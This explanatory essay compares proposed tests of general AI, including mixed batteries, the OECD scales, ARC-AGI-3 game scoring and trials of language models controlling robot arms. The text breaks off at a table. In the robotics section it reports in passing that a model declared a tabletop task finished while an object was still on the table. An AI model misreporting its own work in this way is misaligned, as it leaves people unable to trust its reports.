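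Adams and colleagues propose scoring every event on the same five levels of proficiency. The first four correspond to levels of human performance, which the organisers would establish by having many people take the tests, probably on their phones. The fifth is superhuman and starts at some fixed multiple of the fourth. A standard formula would then turn a system's levels into an overall score that rewards breadth. Adams and colleagues admit that some events are more indicative of intelligence than others and that people may struggle to agree on the weights.

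Software should also write and mark the tests. In one example, a program cuts a video into pieces and shuffles them, and the system being tested must restore the original order. The program can make the task harder by using smaller pieces or adding noise. The score is the share of frames in the right place. Each test comes from a number called a seed. The same seed produces the same test, so researchers can repeat a result. They can also use a new seed to create a test that no system has seen.

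One of the I-athlon's 21 events is embodiment. The system receives a set of sensors and moving parts and has to complete a task in a virtual world, which could be as open-ended as the game Minecraft. It earns a bonus if it adapts when a sensor or limb stops working partway through. The preference for automatic tests largely explains why the world is virtual. A program can create thousands of different kitchens overnight, while a person would have to clean a real kitchen after every attempt. The I-athlon therefore counts control of a body but doesn't require a physical robot. The paper ended with a call for collaborators, but no established competition followed.

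The Tong test ("Tong" is Chinese for "general"), which Yujia Peng and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes place entirely in a simulated environment where the agent deals with objects and other people. Every test therefore involves a body, though again a simulated one. Software can generate an unlimited supply of tasks. The designers define five levels of progress and grade an agent's values as well as its abilities.

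Language-model agents make it harder to say what should count as a switch, because an agent that calls a vision-language-action model to move an arm is also handing work to a specialist. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They reason that developers often don't disclose how the parts work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that the human brain also has specialised parts. But they acknowledge a drawback: a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, which they compare to deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

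Whether a system's parts share information is a more useful distinction than how many parts it has. Suppose a tester mentions in conversation that the blue plate is cracked, and an hour later asks the system to load the dishwasher. In a simple switch system, the robot program never receives the warning. An integrated system could set the plate aside and explain why. Checks like this would take little extra work to add to a battery that already includes a conversation and a robot.

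### A model car and a two-hour conversation

One of the most demanding mixed batteries is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Barnett (2020) wrote *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* so that forecasters would have a definite event to predict. According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a "single unified software system" has to meet all of these criteria:

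| Area | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who ask difficult questions and try to expose it |
| Robot control | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that people can read |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects |
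| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding tasks, with its first answer to each |

The word "unified" is meant to exclude switch systems. Under the rules, for example, the system should be able to explain its answers to the written questions, or name the car's parts and report its progress while it builds the car. This resembles the cracked-plate check because the component that talks must have access to what the component that builds is doing.

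The rules test physical ability without requiring developers to build robots. The system must control a robot well "when equipped with appropriate actuators", meaning suitable motors and grippers, which somebody else can supply.

Another weakness of the robot criterion is that a single demonstration is enough. If a system assembles the car on only one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A developer who kept trying and published the best video would probably pass, even with a robot too unreliable for important work. The Turing test has a similar loophole, because the rules require the system to pass reliably but accept one well-designed demonstration as proof.

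The two written tests predate most current models and are now the less interesting half of the battery. An undated summary on Longterm Wiki rates current systems, with GPT-4o and o3 as its examples, as closest to meeting the language and reasoning criteria and well behind in robotics and coding, though its judgement about coding is out of date.

Forecasters have brought their estimates forward. In October 2025 the community's estimate was October 2033, and in February 2026 it was April 2033. A listing on Metaculus from the second half of 2026 gives 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The same listing gives September 2027 for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass several written tests and learn an Atari game but not control a robot. The robot requirement may explain part of the three-year difference, but the other criteria are also harder, so comparing the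 two dates doesn't isolate its effect.

Forecasters don't always predict an earlier date for AGI when its definition excludes physical tasks. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes an April and May 2026 survey by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as surpassing the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050, about 20 years later than the Metaculus estimate for a system that also has to build a model car. Some of the gap may exist because the forecasters were different people, but the LEAP definition also covers nearly all office work, while the Metaculus definition requires building one model car and passing a few exams. Whether a definition includes a physical task can matter less than how many tasks it covers and how well a system must do them.

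### Nine scales from the OECD

The OECD, an organisation that advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, relies on experts rather than running a set of tests for its 2025 AI Capability Indicators. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts described nine human abilities and divided each into five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. The experts use benchmark results and competitions where they exist and their own judgement where they don't.

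Two of the nine scales are physical. Manipulation covers handling objects, and robotic intelligence covers getting things done in a physical environment. The OECD based its ratings on the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

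At level 2 for manipulation, a robot can handle objects of various shapes and fairly soft materials, but only in a controlled space with little clutter and no time limit. The typical example was a factory arm. At level 3, it would have to handle moderate clutter, changing surroundings and objects that differ in shape, size and weight. Loading a family's dishwasher probably belongs at this level. For robotic intelligence, the best examples were delivery robots and industrial automation, which did set tasks well in structured places but could not reliably carry out tasks with several steps.

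The equal ratings do not mean that AI was as good at handling objects as at problem solving. The experts placed past achievements at the lower levels of each scale and unsolved problems at the upper levels, so nearly every ability was bound to end up in the middle. The OECD acknowledges this.

The ratings also describe the whole field rather than any one system. A language model earned the 3 for language, Google's game-playing program AlphaZero was an example for the 3 in creativity, and delivery robots earned the 2 for robotic intelligence. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine unrelated machines could meet that standard between them, even with no switch connecting them. To measure generality, the experts would have to rate one system on all nine scales.

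AI has changed a great deal since November 2024, so these ratings are now a historical record. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, and a European Commission notice lists updating the indicators among the project's priorities for that year. The project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no revised ratings in June 2026.

The OECD's AI exposure measure (2026) compares AI's level on the nine scales with the levels that different occupations require. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities for the job. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap, followed by production work, then food preparation and serving, then sales. Two of these groups, production and food preparation and serving, involve plenty of manual work. Among physical jobs,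 the gap was larger where the activity isn't standardised. A battery with only one physical task could therefore overstate or understate AI's physical ability, depending on how standardised the task is.

### Three frameworks centred on the mind

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Levels of AGI, which classify systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The levels above 0 (no AI) are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman. An Emerging system is at least as good as an unskilled person, a Competent one at least as good as the median skilled adult, and an Expert one at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The comparison group includes only people who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A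 general system reaches a level if it meets the standard on most tasks.

The framework classifies AI systems into levels, but the battery it needs doesn't exist yet. The paper calls for a standard benchmark and assigns example systems to levels only approximately. In September 2023, it placed the leading language models at the Emerging level.

Morris and colleagues write that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be a requirement for AGI. Their table of levels, however, defines a general system as one that handles a wide range of *non-physical* tasks. If two models did equally well on all mental tasks and one could also cook, clean and repair bicycles, that model would be more general by the stated principle, but both would get the same level in the table.

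*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a battery that people could use. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. The authors start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They choose ten areas and give each one 10% of the total:

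| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

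The definition comes with descriptions of tasks and sample questions, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this over a fixed dataset so that testers could always use the best evaluations available. But two testers may choose different questions and reach different totals.

The battery leaves out motor skills and touch. Its knowledge questions do cover the physical world, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The closest it comes to testing movement is pointer fluency, which measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Pointer fluency is one of ten parts of the speed score.

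The omission stems partly from the battery's origin in tests for people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes abilities for movement and touch, but the usual intelligence tests rarely measure them.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

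The framework's protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a *capability profile*, which has a separate score for each faculty and no overall score. If a system beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, the profile would show both figures.

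Burnell and colleagues include motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", under generation, which means producing outputs of any kind. Generation also covers writing, speech and computer control. The researchers leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of their detailed list for now, although they say all three could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing.

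The framework includes movement, but testers still have to supply the robot tasks. They also have to decide how to combine the scores within a faculty, which will affect how much motor control counts. If they take a simple average, a model that writes and speaks better than almost anyone could get a high score for generation even if it couldn't lift a cup. The authors say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to create tests for five of the ten faculties.

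### Does physical skill belong in general capability?

The main argument for leaving out physical skill is that a robot's score depends partly on its hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. If two models plan a grasp equally well, the one with the better gripper will drop fewer objects, so a laboratory can raise a robot's score by buying it a new hand, without improving the model.

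When robots have different bodies, a difference in scores may come from the bodies rather than the models. Testers can avoid this by giving every model the same body. In Artificial Analysis' dishwasher test, all the models control the same simulated humanoid, so a better body can't explain why one model beats another. Testers could also measure what the body allows by having a person operate it remotely with the same camera images and controls. If the person puts away nine dishes out of ten and the model puts away three, the gripper is not the main reason the model fails. The DeepMind protocol similarly requires people and machines to do the tasks under the same conditions.

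Hardware also affects scores on tests usually considered mental. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10% of their score to speed, including simple reaction time, and a model answers faster on a faster computer. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. A battery that excludes motor control because it depends on hardware should probably exclude reaction time too.

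Morris and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out physical ability: AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities. That was a fair description in 2023, but it is an odd reason to exclude them from a measure of generality, because a test of a machine's range should reveal if it is bad at something most people can do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise this exclusion as unexplained. They argue that treating mental work as more important than physical work is a value judgement that influences which systems people build. They also say that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests. This is true of writing the rules, since it is easy to check whether there is coffee in the cup. But physical tests are harder to run, because a thousand attempts at making coffee require robots, kitchens and people to clean up, whereas a thousand written questions take minutes.

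Supporters of physical tests sometimes rely on the stronger claim that intelligence depends on having a body. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence and predicts that systems with rich senses and the freedom to explore will develop extensive intellectual abilities. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) argues that approaches centred on the brain or computation often overlook how intelligence interacts with a body and its surroundings, which limits their use in complex real situations.

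Even if this claim is true, it is a poor argument for adding a robot test. If a machine can't think well without a body, a machine without one will do badly on mental tests, so those tests are enough to show the problem. If it does well on them, it has managed without a body. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction when they accept that a body may be necessary for some kinds of knowledge. A body would then be part of the route to AGI but wouldn't have to be part of its definition.

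The better argument for including physical skill is that people do so much with their hands. Cooks, nurses, plumbers and parents spend much of the day moving things and adapting to whatever they find. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and an older proposal, the employment test, measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A battery that skips every job that needs hands would be a poor test of either definition.

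Robotics researchers have set their own standards. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively in different tasks, places and bodies, and can learn what it lacks without being redesigned for each task. A longer list of tasks does not by itself qualify a system. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) borrows levels from self-driving cars. A level 1 robot does a single task, and a level 2 robot breaks an instruction into steps from a fixed set of skills. A robot must reach level 4 before it copes reliably with a broad range of tasks it has never seen. By that standard, assembling one model car would be weak evidence of general physical ability.

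A test can reasonably leave out physical ability as long as its name and claims match what it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is about human-level thinking and does not directly predict automation. Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over mathematical research doesn't need to test its physical skills. Requiring those skills can also hide large differences in other abilities. A system that outclassed every living mathematician but couldn't build the Ferrari would fail the Metaculus battery, as would a much weaker system.

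Gary Marcus, one of the organisers of the 2015 workshop, has supported both kinds of definition. In 2022 he proposed five tasks for recognising AGI, including understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Three years later he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which has no cooking task. The two positions are compatible if the later paper's score measures only thinking. But a machine could score 100% without ever having made a cup of coffee, so the positions conflict if readers take that score to mean the machine can do whatever an educated adult can.

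A separate physical score would avoid that misunderstanding without requiring a robot. The OECD's scales already separate manipulation from language and reasoning, and the DeepMind framework could do the same by reporting motor control separately. People who disagree about what "general" means could then still use the same results.

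## What do games and simulated worlds show that written tests do not?

Several of the mixed batteries use simulated worlds because software can keep creating new tasks in them. Schaul and colleagues built their 2011 proposal around this advantage. To apply their practical version of universal intelligence, they wanted testers to draw games at random from an enormous supply, so that a system would always face ones it had never seen.

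The games are written in a *game description language*, a notation in which a short text defines a whole game. A program called an interpreter turns the text into a playable game. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in the language used for Stanford University's game-playing competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Testers would generate texts at random, favouring short ones, and could stop after any number of games. Using more games would make the result more accurate.

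Most random texts would make poor games. Schaul and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the ranking, because every system loses an impossible game and any reasonable one learns a trivial game, so the games in between decide the order. But if only one game in 50 is worth playing, most testing time is wasted unless software removes the bad games first, which they also suggest. The language used to describe the games matters too, since a board-game language produces tests of board-game skills. Schaul and colleagues would build a 3D game engine into the interpreter to include bodies and movement.

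### What a player has to find out

In the Stanford competition, players received the full rules of each game before they started. Schaul and colleagues wanted players to discover the rules by playing, which requires experimenting, such as pressing a key to see what moves.

A player often has to find information that a written question would supply. In chess the whole board is visible, but in Battleships each shot also helps locate the ships, so choosing what to observe is part of the skill.

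Games also test whether a player can notice its mistakes and recover from them, while a wrong answer in GSM8K only loses a point. Recovery matters more as plans get longer. A player that chooses each move correctly 98% of the time, but can't repair its mistakes, gets through 50 moves only about 36% of the time.

A written test can include questions about all this, such as which key to press first in an unfamiliar game. But a grader can mark only the proposed plan, and can't see whether the model would have changed it if the first key did nothing.

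### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 tests these abilities with 135 small games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark is the third in the series that Chollet began with ARC and that the foundation now runs. The first two consist of puzzles in which the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid.

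The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a slow system is not at a disadvantage. The player gets no instructions and even has to work out what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They rely on ideas the designers consider basic to human thinking, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and fall.

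Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, which a player can sometimes win by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers also checked that the games differ. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models through the companies' servers, and the last 55 are for a competition. These private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so a developer can't prepare for them just by studying the public ones.

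### Counting actions against people's

The designers paid members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis, the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, though this does not mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

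A system's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes, the score is

$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is the human baseline, the median number of actions among players who completed the level. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 would get 1%. To save money, testers stop a run at five times the baseline, when finishing the level would earn only 4%.

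Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A system that plays the first three levels exactly at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that wins all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%, so a system can win every game and still score low.

### Two setups and a very fast rise

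At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the games reserved for commercial models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around the same time, the foundation reworded its standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward, so later models had slightly clearer instructions.

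In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. The company traced part of the low score to the standard setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

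OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation responded that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

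In September, ARC Prize began publishing results for both its standard setup and a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". Keeping information between moves mattered more than how long the model thought about each move.

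With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce that the age of AGI had begun, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6's 7.8% exaggerates the improvement because the two scores came from different setups. On the standard setup, OpenAI's score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, in less than two months.

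The choice of setup can change which company leads. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard setup, at 79%. But ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model, puts GPT-6.2 ahead, at 100% to Fable's 97.7%.

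### The same models on puzzles

GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of grid puzzles that a system solves without interaction. That figure is the share of puzzles solved, while the model's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is based on comparing its number of actions with people's. The higher ARC-AGI-3 score therefore doesn't mean the model is better at games than at puzzles. Both scores are also so close to the maximum that they are little help in judging which ability is stronger.

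The 70.3% on the standard setup is better evidence that a long game depends on memory than that the model is weak at interactive tasks, because the apparent weakness disappears when the model can keep its reasoning. A long game can require the model to remember what it concluded 200 moves earlier, which a puzzle solved in one go never does.

Models further from the maximum are more informative. These are some of the pairs of scores that ARC Prize lists:

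| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The puzzle scores were a poor guide to how three of the models did in the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored almost the same on the puzzles, but Sonnet scored 28 times as much on the games. GPT-5.6 beat Sonnet on the puzzles and scored far lower on the games. The list doesn't name the setup for each score, so differences in setup may explain part of these gaps.

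It is harder to tell which part of playing a game caused the trouble. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovering rules, rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. This suggests that the model could explore and learn rules quite well, and that much of its difficulty was in reading a 64-by-64 grid. The evidence is rough, because the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, the public games are easier than the private ones, and clearing a level is less demanding than clearing it efficiently.

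*ARC-AGI-3*, by contrast, argues that reading the grid can't have been the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run Python code on the game's history, and code can find shapes and coordinates that the model might miss by itself. The two experiments are compatible if the model was good at working out rules but bad at reading the grid.

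### Games that people play for fun

ARC-AGI-3's designers invented games for their test, while Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, start from games that people already enjoy. They argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so all human games together cover nearly every human skill. A model that could learn any of these games as well as a person, given the same time, would have a very broad set of abilities.

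Researchers collected 7,500 chart entries from Apple's App Store in 15 countries, along with popular independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected those that a player could finish in a few minutes and a program could score. For each of the 100 remaining games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version with keyboard controls. Software checked each version for bugs, and a researcher played it and requested changes until it worked well. A new game took about 30 minutes to make.

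The human baseline comes from 106 people recruited online, who each played ten of the games, with two minutes per game. Seven models also played, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received a description of each game, and the game paused every second while they chose their next moves.

Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and combined each model's scores with a geometric mean. The best model scored 8.5 overall. A geometric mean gives low scores a lot of weight. If a model matches the median human score in one game and gets the minimum score of 1 in another, its geometric mean is 10, although its ordinary average is 50.5. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games, which sharply lowered their overall scores. In most of the other games, they scored between 10 and 30.

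The models struggled most with games that required memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause. Ying and colleagues considered them because a model could send only five sets of moves per second of play, but the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters. All seven models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so the 8.5 shows how models performed in early 2026 and is a poor guide to current ones.

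In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave language models control of an agent in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D laboratory modelled on animal experiments. The tasks included judging distances, keeping track of objects that had gone out of sight and using tools. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. That result is now dated, because several generations of models have appeared since. The design is still useful because children, animals and machines can all attempt the same kind of task without language.

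### Telling models apart

Games may distinguish between models that score similarly on written tests. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), Momentè, Suglia and colleagues compared written benchmarks such as MMLU with dialogue games such as Taboo and found that the games were better at telling stronger and weaker models apart.

The models also took short tests of particular mental abilities. Scores on logical and causal reasoning correlated with scores on both benchmarks and games. Working memory and other abilities used to control one's own thinking correlated more closely with game scores than with benchmark scores, as did social and emotional skills. This fits what the games require, since a Taboo player, for example, has to keep the forbidden words in mind and guess how the other player will interpret a clue.

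A harder written exam might separate the models just as well, so the finding applies to the particular benchmarks and games used. Games also separate models less well as the models improve. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed four models within three percentage points of one another at the top of ARC-AGI-3, all at 97.5% or higher. The top scores on ARC-AGI-2 are about as close together.

### Can developers train for new games?

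As chess programs show, a game can be as narrow a test as a quiz, and developers can train for it. Schaul and colleagues propose to keep changing the games, which AI GameStore makes easy by letting people request new variants of each game. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their games private as a further precaution.

New games stop a model from memorising solutions, but its developer can still train it on the format. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can invent puzzles in the benchmark's style, solve them and check the answers. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two ARC benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

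Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup in about six months. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the rise, because the test games are private and their mechanics differ from those of the public games. Better general reasoning could explain it, but so could practice on thousands of similar grid games. The scores alone don't show which, and companies rarely disclose what they train on.

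The 2026 competition showed that a team can evidently get a high score with a fairly modest model by designing a system for this one kind of game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tested its guesses about each game with short bursts of moves, wrote the confirmed rules to files, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the commercial models, which played different games under different conditions.

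Generating more games of the same kind is therefore a weak defence, because developers can generate them too. Testers would learn more from a new format that appears after a model's release. If the model had only practised grid games, its advantage should shrink when the grid, the controls and the kind of goal all change. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is weak evidence, because it is a single successful run and the game is a sequel to one that people have written about at length.

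Even a new format may leave out much of what makes ordinary life difficult. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. It does not regret that GPT-6 Astra did so well, but it doesn't call the model AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the result impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

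## How well do language models control robots?

Researchers can check Marcus's prediction by connecting the same models to robots. Many began doing so in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra turned out to be much better at moving a robot arm than earlier language models.

### From giving orders to moving the arm

*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea of running a robot with a language model to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022, before ChatGPT. Asked to clean up a spill, SayCan's language model listed the steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill. It had enough general knowledge not to use a placemat as a rag. But it couldn't move the robot, so other software had to turn each step into movements, which proved harder. From 2023, vision-language-action models such as RT-2, trained on large collections of robot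 demonstrations, produced the movements themselves.

General-purpose models without that training still struggled. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an experiment in which models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote control code for seven manipulation tasks. The models failed without building blocks designed by people. Extra software that debugged their code and saved useful functions for later made up for the missing building blocks.

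In August 2026, robotics and general AI still looked fairly separate. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that progress in robotics was only weakly tied to progress in the leading general models. Robotics companies trained their own models on their own data, and small language models were already good enough to understand commands.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks later, on 3 September. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The fifth attempt was very good. Other people had Astra slice cucumbers and drive a car around a car park. Videos like these are weak evidence of reliability, because viewers don't see the failures. But Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot manipulation, ahead of models built specifically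 for robots.

Astra surprised roboticists by specifying exact gripper positions without special robot training, instead of handing instructions to a robot model. By November, language models held the first two places in Playground's ranking of robot policies.

### One attempt, move by move

*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six language models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. One task is to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, and another is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door.

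On each turn, the model receives two 256-by-256-pixel images, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. It also receives 12 numbers that describe the gripper's position, angle and opening, but no coordinates for the objects. The model replies with one command, which gives a new position in metres, an angle if necessary, and whether the gripper should open or close. It must also include a short note explaining the move. Software then moves the arm in a straight line, and the model receives new images and readings.

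The readings help the model detect mistakes. For example, if the fingers have closed completely, they aren't holding anything. The instructions also tell the model to lift an object a few centimetres after gripping it and check in both images that it has risen.

The model can send up to 80 commands, and the arm can move for up to 45 seconds in total. After every small movement, a program checks whether the task is complete and stops the attempt if it is. The model can also declare that it has finished, but this declaration is always wrong because the program would already have stopped a successful attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 once declared that it had finished after putting the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket, while the soup was still on the table.

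GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 44%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 43%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the difference is too small to show that either model is better. The models did fairly well when they only had to put an object somewhere, and worse when the exact arrangement mattered or the task had many steps.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

A success rate doesn't reveal whether a model misunderstood the task or dropped the object. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, separated these problems better by testing four language models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with four tracks:

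- Instruction following: choosing an object by its colour, size, number or a logical condition, and picking it up.
- Spatial reasoning: relative positions, sorting and stacking.
- General manipulation: a range of physical skills, such as pouring, scooping, inserting and using both arms.
- Robustness: the instruction tasks again, with changes to the lighting, camera position, image quality, wording or starting pose.

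All four models used the same harness and received no demonstrations or task-specific advice. The scores include credit for completing part of a task, so a score of 46.7 does not mean that the model finished 46.7% of the tasks. The table compares the language models with four dedicated robot policies from the benchmark's leaderboard:

| System | Type | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
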